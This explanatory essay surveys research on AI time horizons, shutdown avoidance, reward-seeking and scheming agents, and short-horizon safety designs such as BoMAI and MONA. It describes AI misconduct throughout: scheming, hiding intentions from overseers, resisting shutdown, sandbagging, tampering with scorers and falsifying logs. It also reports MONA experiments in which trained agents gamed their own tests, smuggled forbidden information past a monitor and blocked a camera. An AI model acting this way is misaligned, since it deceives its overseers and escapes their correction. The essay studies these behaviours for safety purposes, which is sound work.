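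Carlsmith thinks longer episodes raise the risk somewhat. A model trained on month-long episodes still gets no reward for caring about the next century, but it gets more practice in thinking about distant consequences, and a long-term goal could build on those habits. Developers may also want their models to have long-term goals. A company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for the result of every training run, so it may reward decisions that look likely to increase that profit.

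He puts the chance of substantial scheming at about 25 per cent for a capable, goal-directed model trained by standard methods on a varied set of long real-world tasks. He thinks training on shorter tasks might lower that chance.

### Shutdown in situations that training never covered

Thorstad objected that the power-seeking theorems count goals without modelling how an agent acquires one. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adds a simple model of training. It considers every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and assumes that the agent ends up with one of these at random.

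One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent could have learned either to get the coin or to reach the end of the level, since both goals fit its training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent reaches a new state from which it can't return to any state it visited in training, and it can either shut down or carry on. The rewards it attaches to these new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so swapping them gives another goal that fits that behaviour equally well. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly makes carrying on best, provided the agent is patient enough. With n such states, at least n out of every n+1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, in the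 same voting sense as in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

Krakovna and Kramar require the discounted number of visits to the new state to exceed 1. If the agent first reaches the state after d steps and then stays there, this number is γᵈ⁻¹/(1−γ), which gives the following thresholds for how patient the agent must be.

| Steps to reach the state | γ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
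| 50 | 0.94 |

Krakovna and Kramar assume a high discount factor, but this is less demanding than it sounds. At γ = 0.9, every such state within 22 steps counts. The theorem loses all force only at γ = 0.

The threshold is low because the agent collects the shutdown reward once but the other reward repeatedly, and no reward is negative. If the agent kept collecting the shutdown reward forever, as in Turner and colleagues' model, no state could meet the corresponding condition at any γ below 1. So for a moderately short-sighted agent, the result depends on how the model represents shutdown.

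Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that their assumptions are simplifications. Perhaps the least realistic is that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those that fit its training, since training may favour some of them, such as the simpler ones. They also keep the discount factor fixed. Their model allows many rewards that are consistent with training, but an agent that learned its goal from experience could also have learned a different horizon. Their theorem therefore gives the consequences of a given horizon but can't be used to predict which horizon training will produce.

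### Agents that care only about their score

Carlsmith describes a kind of short-sighted agent, the "reward-on-the-episode seeker", that aims only for a high reward in the current episode. It would be less dangerous than a schemer, but it would still tamper with the scoring if it could, and it would hide its intentions from its overseers if they might otherwise stop it before the episode ended. In a long enough episode, it could have reason to join an attempt to seize power.

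An agent that cares only about reward from its current episode wouldn't contribute to a takeover that came too late to affect that reward. If its episode lasted a day and no takeover could succeed for at least six months, it would have no reason to hide a flaw in its company's code for a later AI to exploit. If it learned that other AIs were planning a takeover, and it would get a higher reward for reporting them, it would report them. It also wouldn't fail on purpose, as a schemer might, to seem less capable on a task that people could check. If asked to break into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, it would do its best, because anyone can see whether the banana is there.

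A short-sighted agent would also be fairly easy to expose. Developers could truthfully offer it a high reward for bad behaviour, and it would accept even if it knew they would retrain it afterwards. A schemer might decline to protect its longer-term plans. This test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who have often set traps for their models may struggle to convince them.

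Evidence that a model seeks reward doesn't by itself show how far ahead it plans. OpenAI notes that a model may value its grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* examines whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align, and finds the strongest case for concern when models please their overseers now to achieve something else later.

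*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that wanting reward for the episode is only one of several similar motives that training could produce. It calls agents with any of these motives fitness-seekers, because they want something closely tied to whether training keeps their behaviour. Some could be even more short-sighted than Carlsmith's reward-seeker. When developers give one reward at the end of an episode, an agent that cares only about the return from its current action behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole episode. It may still be safer, since it could hardly take over the world in a single action. But it might cooperate with itself across successive actions to do so, and Redwood Research isn't much reassured by the obstacles to that.

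If an agent does care about the whole episode, its incentive to seek power depends heavily on what it considers the episode to be. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which may be shorter than one conversation or include work from many conversations. An agent that gets its reward as soon as it finishes a small piece of work probably has no time to disempower anyone. If an agent instead regards its entire deployment as one episode, a takeover could become the best way to get a high score.

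An influence-seeker's goal is to be the model developers end up using. It will give up reward now if that helps it get selected, so the honest offer that exposes a reward-seeker wouldn't expose it. Redwood Research worries that developers could create such agents by accident. They might find a model that openly chases reward, train the tendency away or discard the model, and repeat until a model shows no sign of it. That model may be well behaved, or it may be an influence-seeker or a schemer.

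This process is an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, with developers taking the place of the algorithm that copies the best learners. The analogy gives the worry some support, but their learners were far simpler, and nobody in their study was trying to remove a bad motive. Redwood Research presents its types as idealised cases and expects real systems to have a mixture of motives.

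### Promises of reward from the future

A short episode limits a reward-seeker only if nobody can reward it from outside the episode. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research considers three parties that might try. A hostile country could promise to reward an AI later, or to run it in a simulation and reward it there, if it helps undermine its developers now. A misaligned AI that had already taken over could reward the AIs that had helped it. The developers could also promise to have a far more capable AI judge today's behaviour and reward it accordingly.

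Redwood Research thinks it worryingly likely that reward-seekers would respond to such distant incentives, and considers the available countermeasures somewhat unreliable. This is speculative. The agent would have to believe the promise and count a reward that arrives years later as the kind it wants. Training on immediate rewards doesn't determine whether it would count such a reward, for the same reason that it doesn't determine whether a model wants gold coins for ten minutes or forever.

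One of the simpler countermeasures applies to AIs that monitor other AIs for misbehaviour. Redwood Research suggests keeping no records of the monitor's runs, so that nobody could later train on them. This removes one way of rewarding the monitor afterwards, but someone with enough computing power might find others.

### Whether capable agents become far-sighted

Some AI alignment writers doubt that a highly capable, short-sighted agent is a realistic aim. They argue that the thinking needed to make things happen is much the same at any timescale, just as agents with different goals reason about rocks in the same way. They add that nobody knows how to separate thinking about long-term outcomes from caring about them, so training that produces a system capable of thinking about them will probably produce one that also cares about them. They accept that a capable short-sighted agent could exist,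 but consider it very unnatural.

They also point out that a truly myopic agent would have no reason to seek power as a means to later ends, so producing one must be at least as hard as producing an agent without that incentive. This is true but a weak objection, because making the agent short-sighted might be the easiest way to remove the incentive.

Their opponents reply that intelligence and goals can vary independently. A brilliant machine could want paperclips and still prefer one now to a hundred in a minute. Its impatience wouldn't make it any worse at reasoning. People also often think about things without caring about them, as when an actuary calculates the life expectancy of strangers.

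The paperclip example shows that an agent can be highly capable and have a high time preference, which both sides accept. It doesn't show that training would produce such an agent. There is no better support for the claim that thinking about the long term comes with caring about it, and the actuary example is evidence against a close link between the two. A rational agent's discount rate doesn't seem to need to match something in the world, such as interest rates or the speed at which paperclips decay, although this has been suggested. Interest rates affect the best way to get paperclips by a given date, but they don't determine how much an agent should care about that date.

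A better argument for long-term goals comes from Redwood Research, which suggests that when an agent with mixed motives reflects on what it wants, even a small long-term motive could win out over a stronger short-term one. The long-term motive gives the agent a reason to preserve that motive, while a desire for reward now gives it no reason to care what it will want next month. Redwood Research adds that this advantage isn't certain, because changing the agent's motives also has short-term effects. It also expects concepts such as "reward" to give little guidance to an agent powerful enough to control the reward process.

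An influence-seeker might become more far-sighted without any reflection. Once it has secured its place in deployment, it may have little more influence to gain in the near term. Any slight concern it has for its influence in later years would then affect more of its decisions.

Carlsmith doubts that reflection naturally leads agents to care about the distant future. Many thoughtful people still choose to focus on the near future. He worries that AI safety researchers, some of whom care deeply about the distant future, too readily assume that any rational mind would come to agree with them.

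Redwood Research's argument from reflection assumes the agent has at least a little long-term concern, so it doesn't apply to a purely myopic agent. But such an agent would have no reason to protect its short-sightedness. It would accept a little more reward now in exchange for becoming more patient later. Its horizon would stay short only as long as nobody, including the agent itself, had a reason to change it.

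### What language models choose when they can wait

Researchers have begun to measure time preference in language models, mostly by offering them a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices. The usual formula for human impatience divides a reward's value by 1 + kD after a delay of D days, so a higher k means more impatience. People had a k of about 0.013, at which a reward loses half its value in 77 days. The language models had a k below 0.005, so a reward would take more than 200 days to lose half its value.

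On this measure the models were three to eight times more patient than people, but their patience was unstable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a four-billion-parameter model less patient and an eight-billion-parameter model more patient. *Sparks of Rationality (2026)* found that, in most of the models it tested, the tendency to wait didn't vary with the size of the reward and the length of the delay in the way that any normal form of discounting would predict.

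It isn't clear whose preferences such questions measure. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance (2025)* reproduces one model's explanation of its answers. The model wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate typical of people. Such explanations can be wrong, but imitating people would account for the answers as well as impatience would. *EconEvals (2025)* avoids some of the ambiguity by asking models to choose for a user between $100 now and a different sum one month to five years later. This is useful for measuring the advice a model gives, but it has little to do with how far ahead the model's own goals extend.

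Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a stated deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The four-billion-parameter model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Yet its internal activity distinguished between horizons ranging from seconds to centuries. In this small model at least, representing a long horizon was separate from acting on it, which fits poorly with the claim that the two always occur together.

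The researchers could also shift the model's preference by adding a signal to its internal activity. The strongest setting that worked well multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and stronger settings degraded the model's writing. They call the evidence suggestive. If the method also worked on larger models, developers might be able to adjust a model's horizon directly instead of hoping that short episodes will produce the one they want.

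Of the 30 models that took the deadline test, only leading commercial ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that could arrive in time in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. High capability therefore didn't stop these models from working within a stated short horizon. Some of the smaller Claude models achieved this with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. A model that respects a deadline in a question about money may still have goals that extend past it. The agents in the ExploitGym runs may have had such goals when they gathered information that only others would be around to use.

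## Two designs that rely on short horizons

Developers who train an agent on short episodes can't be sure that it will care only about what happens within them. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs in which a short horizon is a more reliable safeguard. Boxed Myopic AI, a theoretical design from 2019, builds the horizon into the algorithm and seals the agent in a room, so that it can't affect the outside world until the horizon has passed. MONA, a method that Google DeepMind tested in 2025, trains an agent on one action at a time and leaves long-term planning to an overseer.

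### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, consider an agent that learns to maximise reward and becomes far more capable than people. By default, it would have a reason to take over the world, because it could then give itself the highest possible reward for as long as it ran. They designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) to remove that reason, however capable the agent becomes.

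BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator responds by entering text and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button for the room's only door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The next episode begins when an operator returns and the door locks again.

The argument for safety is that BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and the operator can't leave until the episode is over. By then all of the episode's rewards have been given out, so no change to the outside world would help BoMAI get more of the reward it is maximising.

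Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to run a program at home that would give BoMAI control of a thousand computers. An agent that cared about later episodes might find those computers very valuable. BoMAI gains nothing from them, because by then the operator has already entered the last reward BoMAI cares about.

BoMAI can still gain from influence inside the room. If the operator asks it to solve a problem, it has an incentive to give a convincing answer, which will be correct only if the operator is good at spotting wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake later and try again. A team that has learned from a faulty proposal could ask BoMAI for the best argument against the next one.

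They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it wouldn't care enough about the outside world to call the damage off. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good answer to an open threat, but it is less reassuring if the operator leaves with a plan that looks useful and acts on it. BoMAI has no reason to hide anything harmful in the plan, but it also has no reason to avoid harmful side effects unless the operator would notice them before entering the reward.

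### What the agent has to believe

The four steps describe how the room actually works, but BoMAI has to learn this, and it acts on what it believes. It starts with a vast collection of world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards from actions. At the start of each episode, it picks the model that is most probable given its experience so far and uses that model to plan.

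An agent's experience is not always enough to determine which model is right. When the operator enters a reward, the computer stores it in memory. One model might predict the number the operator enters, and another the number stored in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the past perfectly. But an agent that used the second model could expect to gain by tricking the operator, who would then leave and start a process that changed the stored number.

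Cohen and colleagues try to rule out the second kind of model by penalising memory use. Between episodes, a world-model may use unlimited memory to compute what has happened outside. During an episode it has only a fixed number of memory cells, and its starting probability is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each cell. A model in which the reward depends on what the operator does later has to compute that during the episode, so it should need more cells than a model in which only the room matters, which can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. If it needs 20 more and β is 1/2, it starts with about a millionth of the other model's probability, other things being equal, and evidence that fits both models equally well does not change that ratio.

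The safety theorem depends on the "should take more cells" claim, which is an assumption. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model needs more memory than the true model if it represents the outside effects of an episode's actions as influencing that episode's rewards. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

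For evidence, they looked at successful neural networks for ten standard learning problems and found that larger environments tended to need larger networks. The widest layer had 8 to 24 units for environments described by two to four numbers, and 400 to 1,600 units for those described by 24. They offer this mainly to show that the assumption is testable. It gives only weak support because the networks were solving different problems, while the assumption is about models of the same room that differ in whether they also track the world outside.

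A very harsh penalty may also slow the agent's learning. The true model needs memory to represent the room, so a smaller β lowers its starting probability too.

### What "asymptotically" concedes

The theorem describes what happens eventually. It doesn't give a number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe, and it doesn't cover what the agent does before then. For any particular penalty, there may also be some chance that BoMAI never becomes safe.

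Cohen and colleagues give only an informal argument about the early period. At first, a human mentor often chooses BoMAI's actions for a whole episode, but does so less often as BoMAI expects to learn less from the mentor. BoMAI can quickly learn from these episodes that it gets no more reward once the door opens. It never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn this simple fact long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible, but they admit it is hand-waving, and the early period is when a mistaken world-model is most likely.

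The theorem about BoMAI's abilities is asymptotic as well. It shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as its mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, because it would draw every possible conclusion from what it observes, but they don't prove this.

Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a great many alternatives to ensure that the true world is among its models. Cohen and colleagues hope that engineers can eventually carry its safety features over to a practical system, much as the theory of perfect play in games came before programs that play well. But such a system would probably acquire its goals through training, so its developers would again have to ask whether it had stayed short-sighted.

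### What the room adds to the short horizon

If BoMAI ran on an ordinary computer with internet access, it would still maximize only the current episode's reward, but its actions in the outside world could affect that reward before the episode ended. It could pay someone to pressure the operator, or break into the machine that records the rewards. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the break-even calculation, and a longer episode or a faster agent could change the result. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so within a single evaluation.

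However fast BoMAI thinks, it can't acquire power outside the sealed room and use it before the rewards are final. The room therefore blocks even power that an agent could otherwise gain and use before a short deadline.

The room wouldn't be enough without the short horizon, because the operator goes home and comes back. An agent whose horizon included next week's rewards could persuade the operator to change something outside that would raise them. BoMAI could do the same, but it has no incentive to because those rewards fall outside its horizon.

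All this requires that no information leaves the room during an episode. In the design that Cohen and colleagues sketch, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box, with an outer metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. They say the operator would still be safer than a coal miner. They also consider whether someone outside could read the operator's movements from the neutrinos that a human body blocks, which is about one every few years. They think a large company could afford to build this. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

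### Training on one action at a time

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) doesn't require a sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, even when the overseer can't recognise the hack. Such a hack is an unwanted plan that earns a high reward and includes at least two steps that work only in combination, such as disabling a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have caught.

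Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the discounted sum of its present and future rewards. For an action a₀ in state s₀, MONA replaces that sum with

rᴵ(s₀, a₀) + rᴬ(s₀, a₀)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an approval reward, which the overseer gives immediately based on how promising the action looks, regardless of what happens later. To train a neural network this way, the researchers split each recorded run into single steps, add the approval reward to each and treat every step as a complete episode. A reward at the second step therefore does not reinforce the action taken at the first.

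Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that developers train to make money using a computer. It discovers that it can send people ransomware, so the developers penalise it whenever a scanner detects malicious code. Under ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the money it later brings in reinforces the compression. Under MONA, the later money doesn't reinforce the compression, and the overseer has no reason to approve of compressed code more than uncompressed code, even if they have never thought of the trick.

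They also prove that, when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the resulting state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not any later state or reward. It may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In the first of three experiments, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but the researchers didn't instruct it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the first model's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method.

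After about 500 training steps, agents under ordinary training were writing trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. A MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agents scored higher on the tests they had written, but the MONA agents did better on proper tests that neither had seen.

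The starting point was somewhat artificial. The model could already solve most such problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led the model to write trivial tests, while the model learned nothing new from MONA.

It is also not obvious why MONA agents don't write trivial tests, which are as correct as any others and easier to write. When Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, about this in an interview, he thought the grading model probably gave some credit for thorough tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner considers the grader a reasonable stand-in for a person, who would find ten identical tests odd. That is fair, but it means MONA removed only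 the extra incentive to write trivial tests. If the overseer had been indifferent between trivial and thorough tests, the result would have depended on the model's existing habits.

In the second experiment, the same model summarised a fictional loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. The "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted that decision 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

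MONA agents scored close to that limit. Ordinary agents exceeded it, though the monitor hardly ever penalised either group. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, the agent described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with identical finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores didn't change.

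An accident suggests that the monitor wasn't what made the agent hide nationality in its tone. In one run the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment still shows that a reward for the final decision can teach an agent to slip forbidden information into an earlier step, and that MONA prevents this.

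The third experiment is the closest to power-seeking. On a four-by-four board with two boxes, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. Agents with a long optimisation horizon learned to do this. Agents with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in only one box.

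Farquhar and colleagues also tested adding random errors to the approval. Agents then needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with large errors there was a horizon at which they did well without tampering. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, tampering appeared only at longer horizons, as the break-even calculation would suggest. In another test, training with MONA eliminated tampering in an agent that initially tampered every time.

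These demonstrations are small. The language models took only two steps per episode, and none of the agents could gain power useful for many different goals. In a further experiment, two language models bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the models to collude, but the models never did so consistently, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

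### Approval that looks at results

Approval has to come from a forecast rather than from the observed outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had an untrained copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and they used the resulting score as the approval for that summary. The approval therefore included the future reward. Although the researchers still trained the agent one step at a time, it again learned to convey nationality, because the copy responded to the tone of the summaries.

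Farquhar and colleagues rank several kinds of approval by safety. In one of the safest, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and approve of an action if it would help them do so. This is restrictive because judging a plan is often easier than coming up with one. The researchers expect it will often be better for overseers to forecast how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it actually does next.

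Better forecasters can make matters worse. If the overseer used a prediction market to judge the loan summaries, traders might notice the hidden clue to nationality and bet that the summary would lead to a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it existed. At the far end of the ranking, MONA becomes ordinary training, because the overseer waits for the final result and gives each step the same credit that ordinary training would.

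### What MONA gives up

Under MONA, an agent gets no credit for a brilliant action that the overseer considers a mistake. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. MONA will almost always do worse than ordinary training on the reward that developers measure. In the programming experiment, it did better at the actual task because the measured reward was flawed.

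However, a MONA agent can do more than copy the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it can improve on each of the expert's choices. The proof doesn't establish how large that improvement would be on long, difficult tasks.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. Lindner argues that people can detect and fix such tricks more easily, because a single step gives an agent fewer ways to mislead them and starts from a situation they understand. That depends on the size of the step. Sending one command is a small step, but an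 agent that writes and runs a whole program in one step could do a lot of damage before anyone judged it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps well below the size at which one could be unacceptably dangerous, and acknowledge that nobody knows what that size is for a very capable agent.

MONA also does not rule out longer plans. An agent might take the first step of a harmful plan because it happens to look good, and then find that the second step is rewarding too. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training an agent to search for such plans.

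In early 2025, MONA's designers advised against using it on the AI systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too limited in their uses to justify its drawbacks. They recommended better monitoring instead. The case for waiting to use MONA is weaker now that agents have broken into another company's systems during an evaluation.

### Whether approval brings the long-term incentive back

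An overseer who approves of actions for their long-term value may approve of gaining power, because power is useful in the long term. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that this kind of approval could restore the incentives to seek power that developers hope to remove by training one step at a time. Suppose an overseer wants berries and approves of each action according to how many berries she expects it to lead to. She will approve of buying land and keeping the agent switched on, because both lead to more berries. An agent that cares only about approval for its next action will learn to do both.

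In grab-or-build over ten steps, a one-step agent with no overseer grabs, because grabbing gives 1 immediately and building gives 0. If an overseer adds, as approval, the reward she expects from the remaining nine steps, grabbing is worth 1 + 9 = 10 and building is worth 0 + 18 = 18, so the agent builds. This is proposition E.30 with a person's forecast in place of the formula. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval a one-step agent behaves optimally over the full horizon.

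Mistaken forecasts are a further problem. In an example Filan takes from Ngo, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The reader imagines how the book will continue and approves, without realising that the paragraph begins a piece of pro-AI propaganda. The AI gets its reward for a step in a long-term plan that the reader would have rejected if they had understood it.

One reply is that if the overseer sees the agent trying to seize her neighbours' land, she will disapprove, however many berries it would bring. In grab-or-build, she can give building no approval, and the agent will grab. Ngo answers that a person who notices the problem could just as well penalise it under ordinary training.

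When a harmful plan earns reward, ordinary training reinforces it unless someone notices and penalises it, whereas MONA reinforces the first step only if an overseer approves of that step. The experiments support this distinction, because the researchers gave both methods the same rewards for the tests and the loan summaries, and only ordinary training led to multi-step hacking. Lindner adds that the early steps of such plans usually look strange, so an overseer who doesn't know what the agent is planning will still tend to prefer an ordinary action.

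Defenders of approval also point out that a dangerous plan needs approval at many separate steps. But the judgements may not be independent, because an overseer who wrongly believes that a plan leads to more berries may approve every step for the same reason.

Some of them would drop the forecast and train the model to match what the overseer would have done. The model then gains nothing by manipulating her, because nobody judges its actions by their effects. This addresses the point about manipulation, but it is a different method from MONA. The overseer might also acquire power to carry out her own plans, and a faithful imitator would do the same. To predict her actions well, the model might even have to learn to reason about the long term as she does.

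Much of the disagreement is about whether people can judge an action without forecasting its results. Those who think this is possible point out that people mostly rely on habits and rules. Hardly anyone has to calculate the consequences before rejecting killing one patient to save five others with the organs. They also expect overseers to be more capable than the agents they train, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo replies that a useful agent will have to find new strategies, and nobody has rules for judging individual steps in a strategy they have never seen. He seems right about novel work, but for routine work, such as paying invoices, an overseer can approve of following the usual procedure without forecasting the results.

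An overseer who can't judge an email when the agent sends it might want to wait for the reply. Ngo warns that waiting gives the agent a reason to manipulate what the overseer eventually sees. The loan experiment with the untrained copy shows a simple version of this problem.

MONA therefore removes the agent's own reason to prepare for later rewards, but not the overseer's. An agent helping to run a company could win approval for requesting wider access to the company's databases, because the access would obviously be useful next month. It would have no incentive to acquire access that looked pointless to the overseer, even if that access would later prove useful. The agent therefore seeks only the power that the overseer thinks it should have, and the overseer can be wrong about that.

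### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorem about shutdown buttons discussed above, proposes a way to prevent resistance to shutdown without shortening the agent's horizon. His agents would have preferences only between sequences of events of the same length. Such an agent prefers collecting four coins in five steps to collecting three in five steps. But it has no preference between four coins in five steps and one coin in two steps, so it has no reason to keep itself running longer.

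Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to train such agents in 2026. Their agents collected coins in gridworlds, where they could press a button to make the game last longer. In an example based on these games, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent usually presses it to reach more coins. Cullen and colleagues used a reward designed to make agents choose each available length equally often, so a neutral agent presses the button half the time. Their agents came close to this ideal and collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length they chose.

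Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent do much worse. If the longer game offered 100 coins and the shorter one only 1, the neutral agent would average 50.5, while an ordinary agent would get 100. The loss grows with the value of the extra time. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing an agent only with others that run for the same length of time, and they accept that this differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

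Neutrality also leaves the agent with an incentive to acquire resources. Within a run of a given length, the agent plans to the end, so it still has reason to gain any power whose benefits would outweigh the effort of getting it by then. A short horizon reduces this incentive, but the agent can still benefit from resisting shutdown even with only a few steps left.

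## Whether short-horizon systems can do long jobs

A short horizon provides no protection if developers find it too limiting and build far-sighted systems instead. MONA already gives up some performance for safety, and an agent that couldn't help with jobs longer than a day would give up far more. The protection therefore depends largely on whether short-horizon systems can help with jobs that take months or years, such as running a company or a research programme.

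### People in charge of short-term systems

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that people would lose little by keeping to short-term systems. They call a goal long-term if it takes planning on the scale of a world takeover, over long periods and involving many people. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification are short-term goals in this sense, because someone can judge the product on its own merits. Maximising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident in the strategy until the company has carried it out.

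They argue that humanity would lose control to AI only if two things were true. First, some powerful AI system must have long-term goals, which they accept for the sake of argument. Second, such systems must be so much more useful in several key fields that anyone without them would fall far behind. They doubt the second condition, because people would have short-term AI systems to help them compete. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

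Barak and Edelman expect the human-led firm to keep up because the world becomes less predictable further ahead. A sophisticated weather model forecasts the next few days much better than a simple one, but its advantage fades over longer periods. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence beyond some point hardly improves a forecast, or a plan that depends on it. They therefore expect AI to have a much greater advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. People could understand why an AI adviser recommended selling a product at a loss to gain market share, but they would have to follow an AI chief executive blindly if its strategy were too complex to explain.

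They cite Swedish army entrance tests as evidence. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that experience and abilities the tests don't measure also matter, and that companies don't always choose the best person. Edelman agreed this might be the essay's weakest point. In the same data, heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so ability may well matter more in larger firms.

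The argument about prediction is better, but it applies mainly to elaborate plans. Money and computing power are useful in most possible futures, so an agent that can't predict the future has even more reason to want them.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term goals are hard to train. If an agent is rewarded only at the end, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through fifty steps. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train language models that reason through long problems, so this obstacle has proved smaller than it looked.

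Barak and Edelman also define "short-term" broadly enough to include the tasks that OpenAI set in ExploitGym, since a scorer could judge each task's result on its own merits. Yet agents working on those tasks broke into another company's systems. Even if Barak and Edelman are right about takeovers that need years of strategy, systems that are short-term in their sense can still have reasons to seek power.

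### Relying on some AIs to contain others

Christiano agreed that AI systems would probably have their greatest advantage on short, well-defined tasks. He thought deliberately focusing on narrow systems could postpone the danger considerably, though not indefinitely. But if AI systems become better than people at short tasks, people will need other AI systems to catch the ones that misbehave, and those systems may join the misbehavior if they have the same faults.

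Barak replied that prevention might still be feasible. AI helps attackers break into computers, but it also helps defenders secure them, and better security protects against human criminals too. Christiano considered computer security an unusually favourable case and expected other weak points to be harder to protect.

Edelman asked whether the defenders would need long-term goals to side with the attackers. Christiano said they would, and described how systems could acquire such goals without anyone wanting them to. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and judges the software by its first hour in use. The AI learns to hide complaints and falsify logs. The company discovers this weeks later, labels these cases as failures and trains on them. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or to tamper only in ways that people won't discover later. In the second case, the company has taught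 it to consider what will happen weeks later. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40 per cent chance that tampering of this kind would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time.

Edelman answered that a company has reasons to prevent this, just as it has reasons not to employ someone who falsifies its accounts. Business leaders would expect the tampering to hurt them unless it stayed almost perfectly hidden. Christiano agreed that it would do companies some harm, but he thought they could often remove the visible problems by retraining the AI, without fixing the cause.

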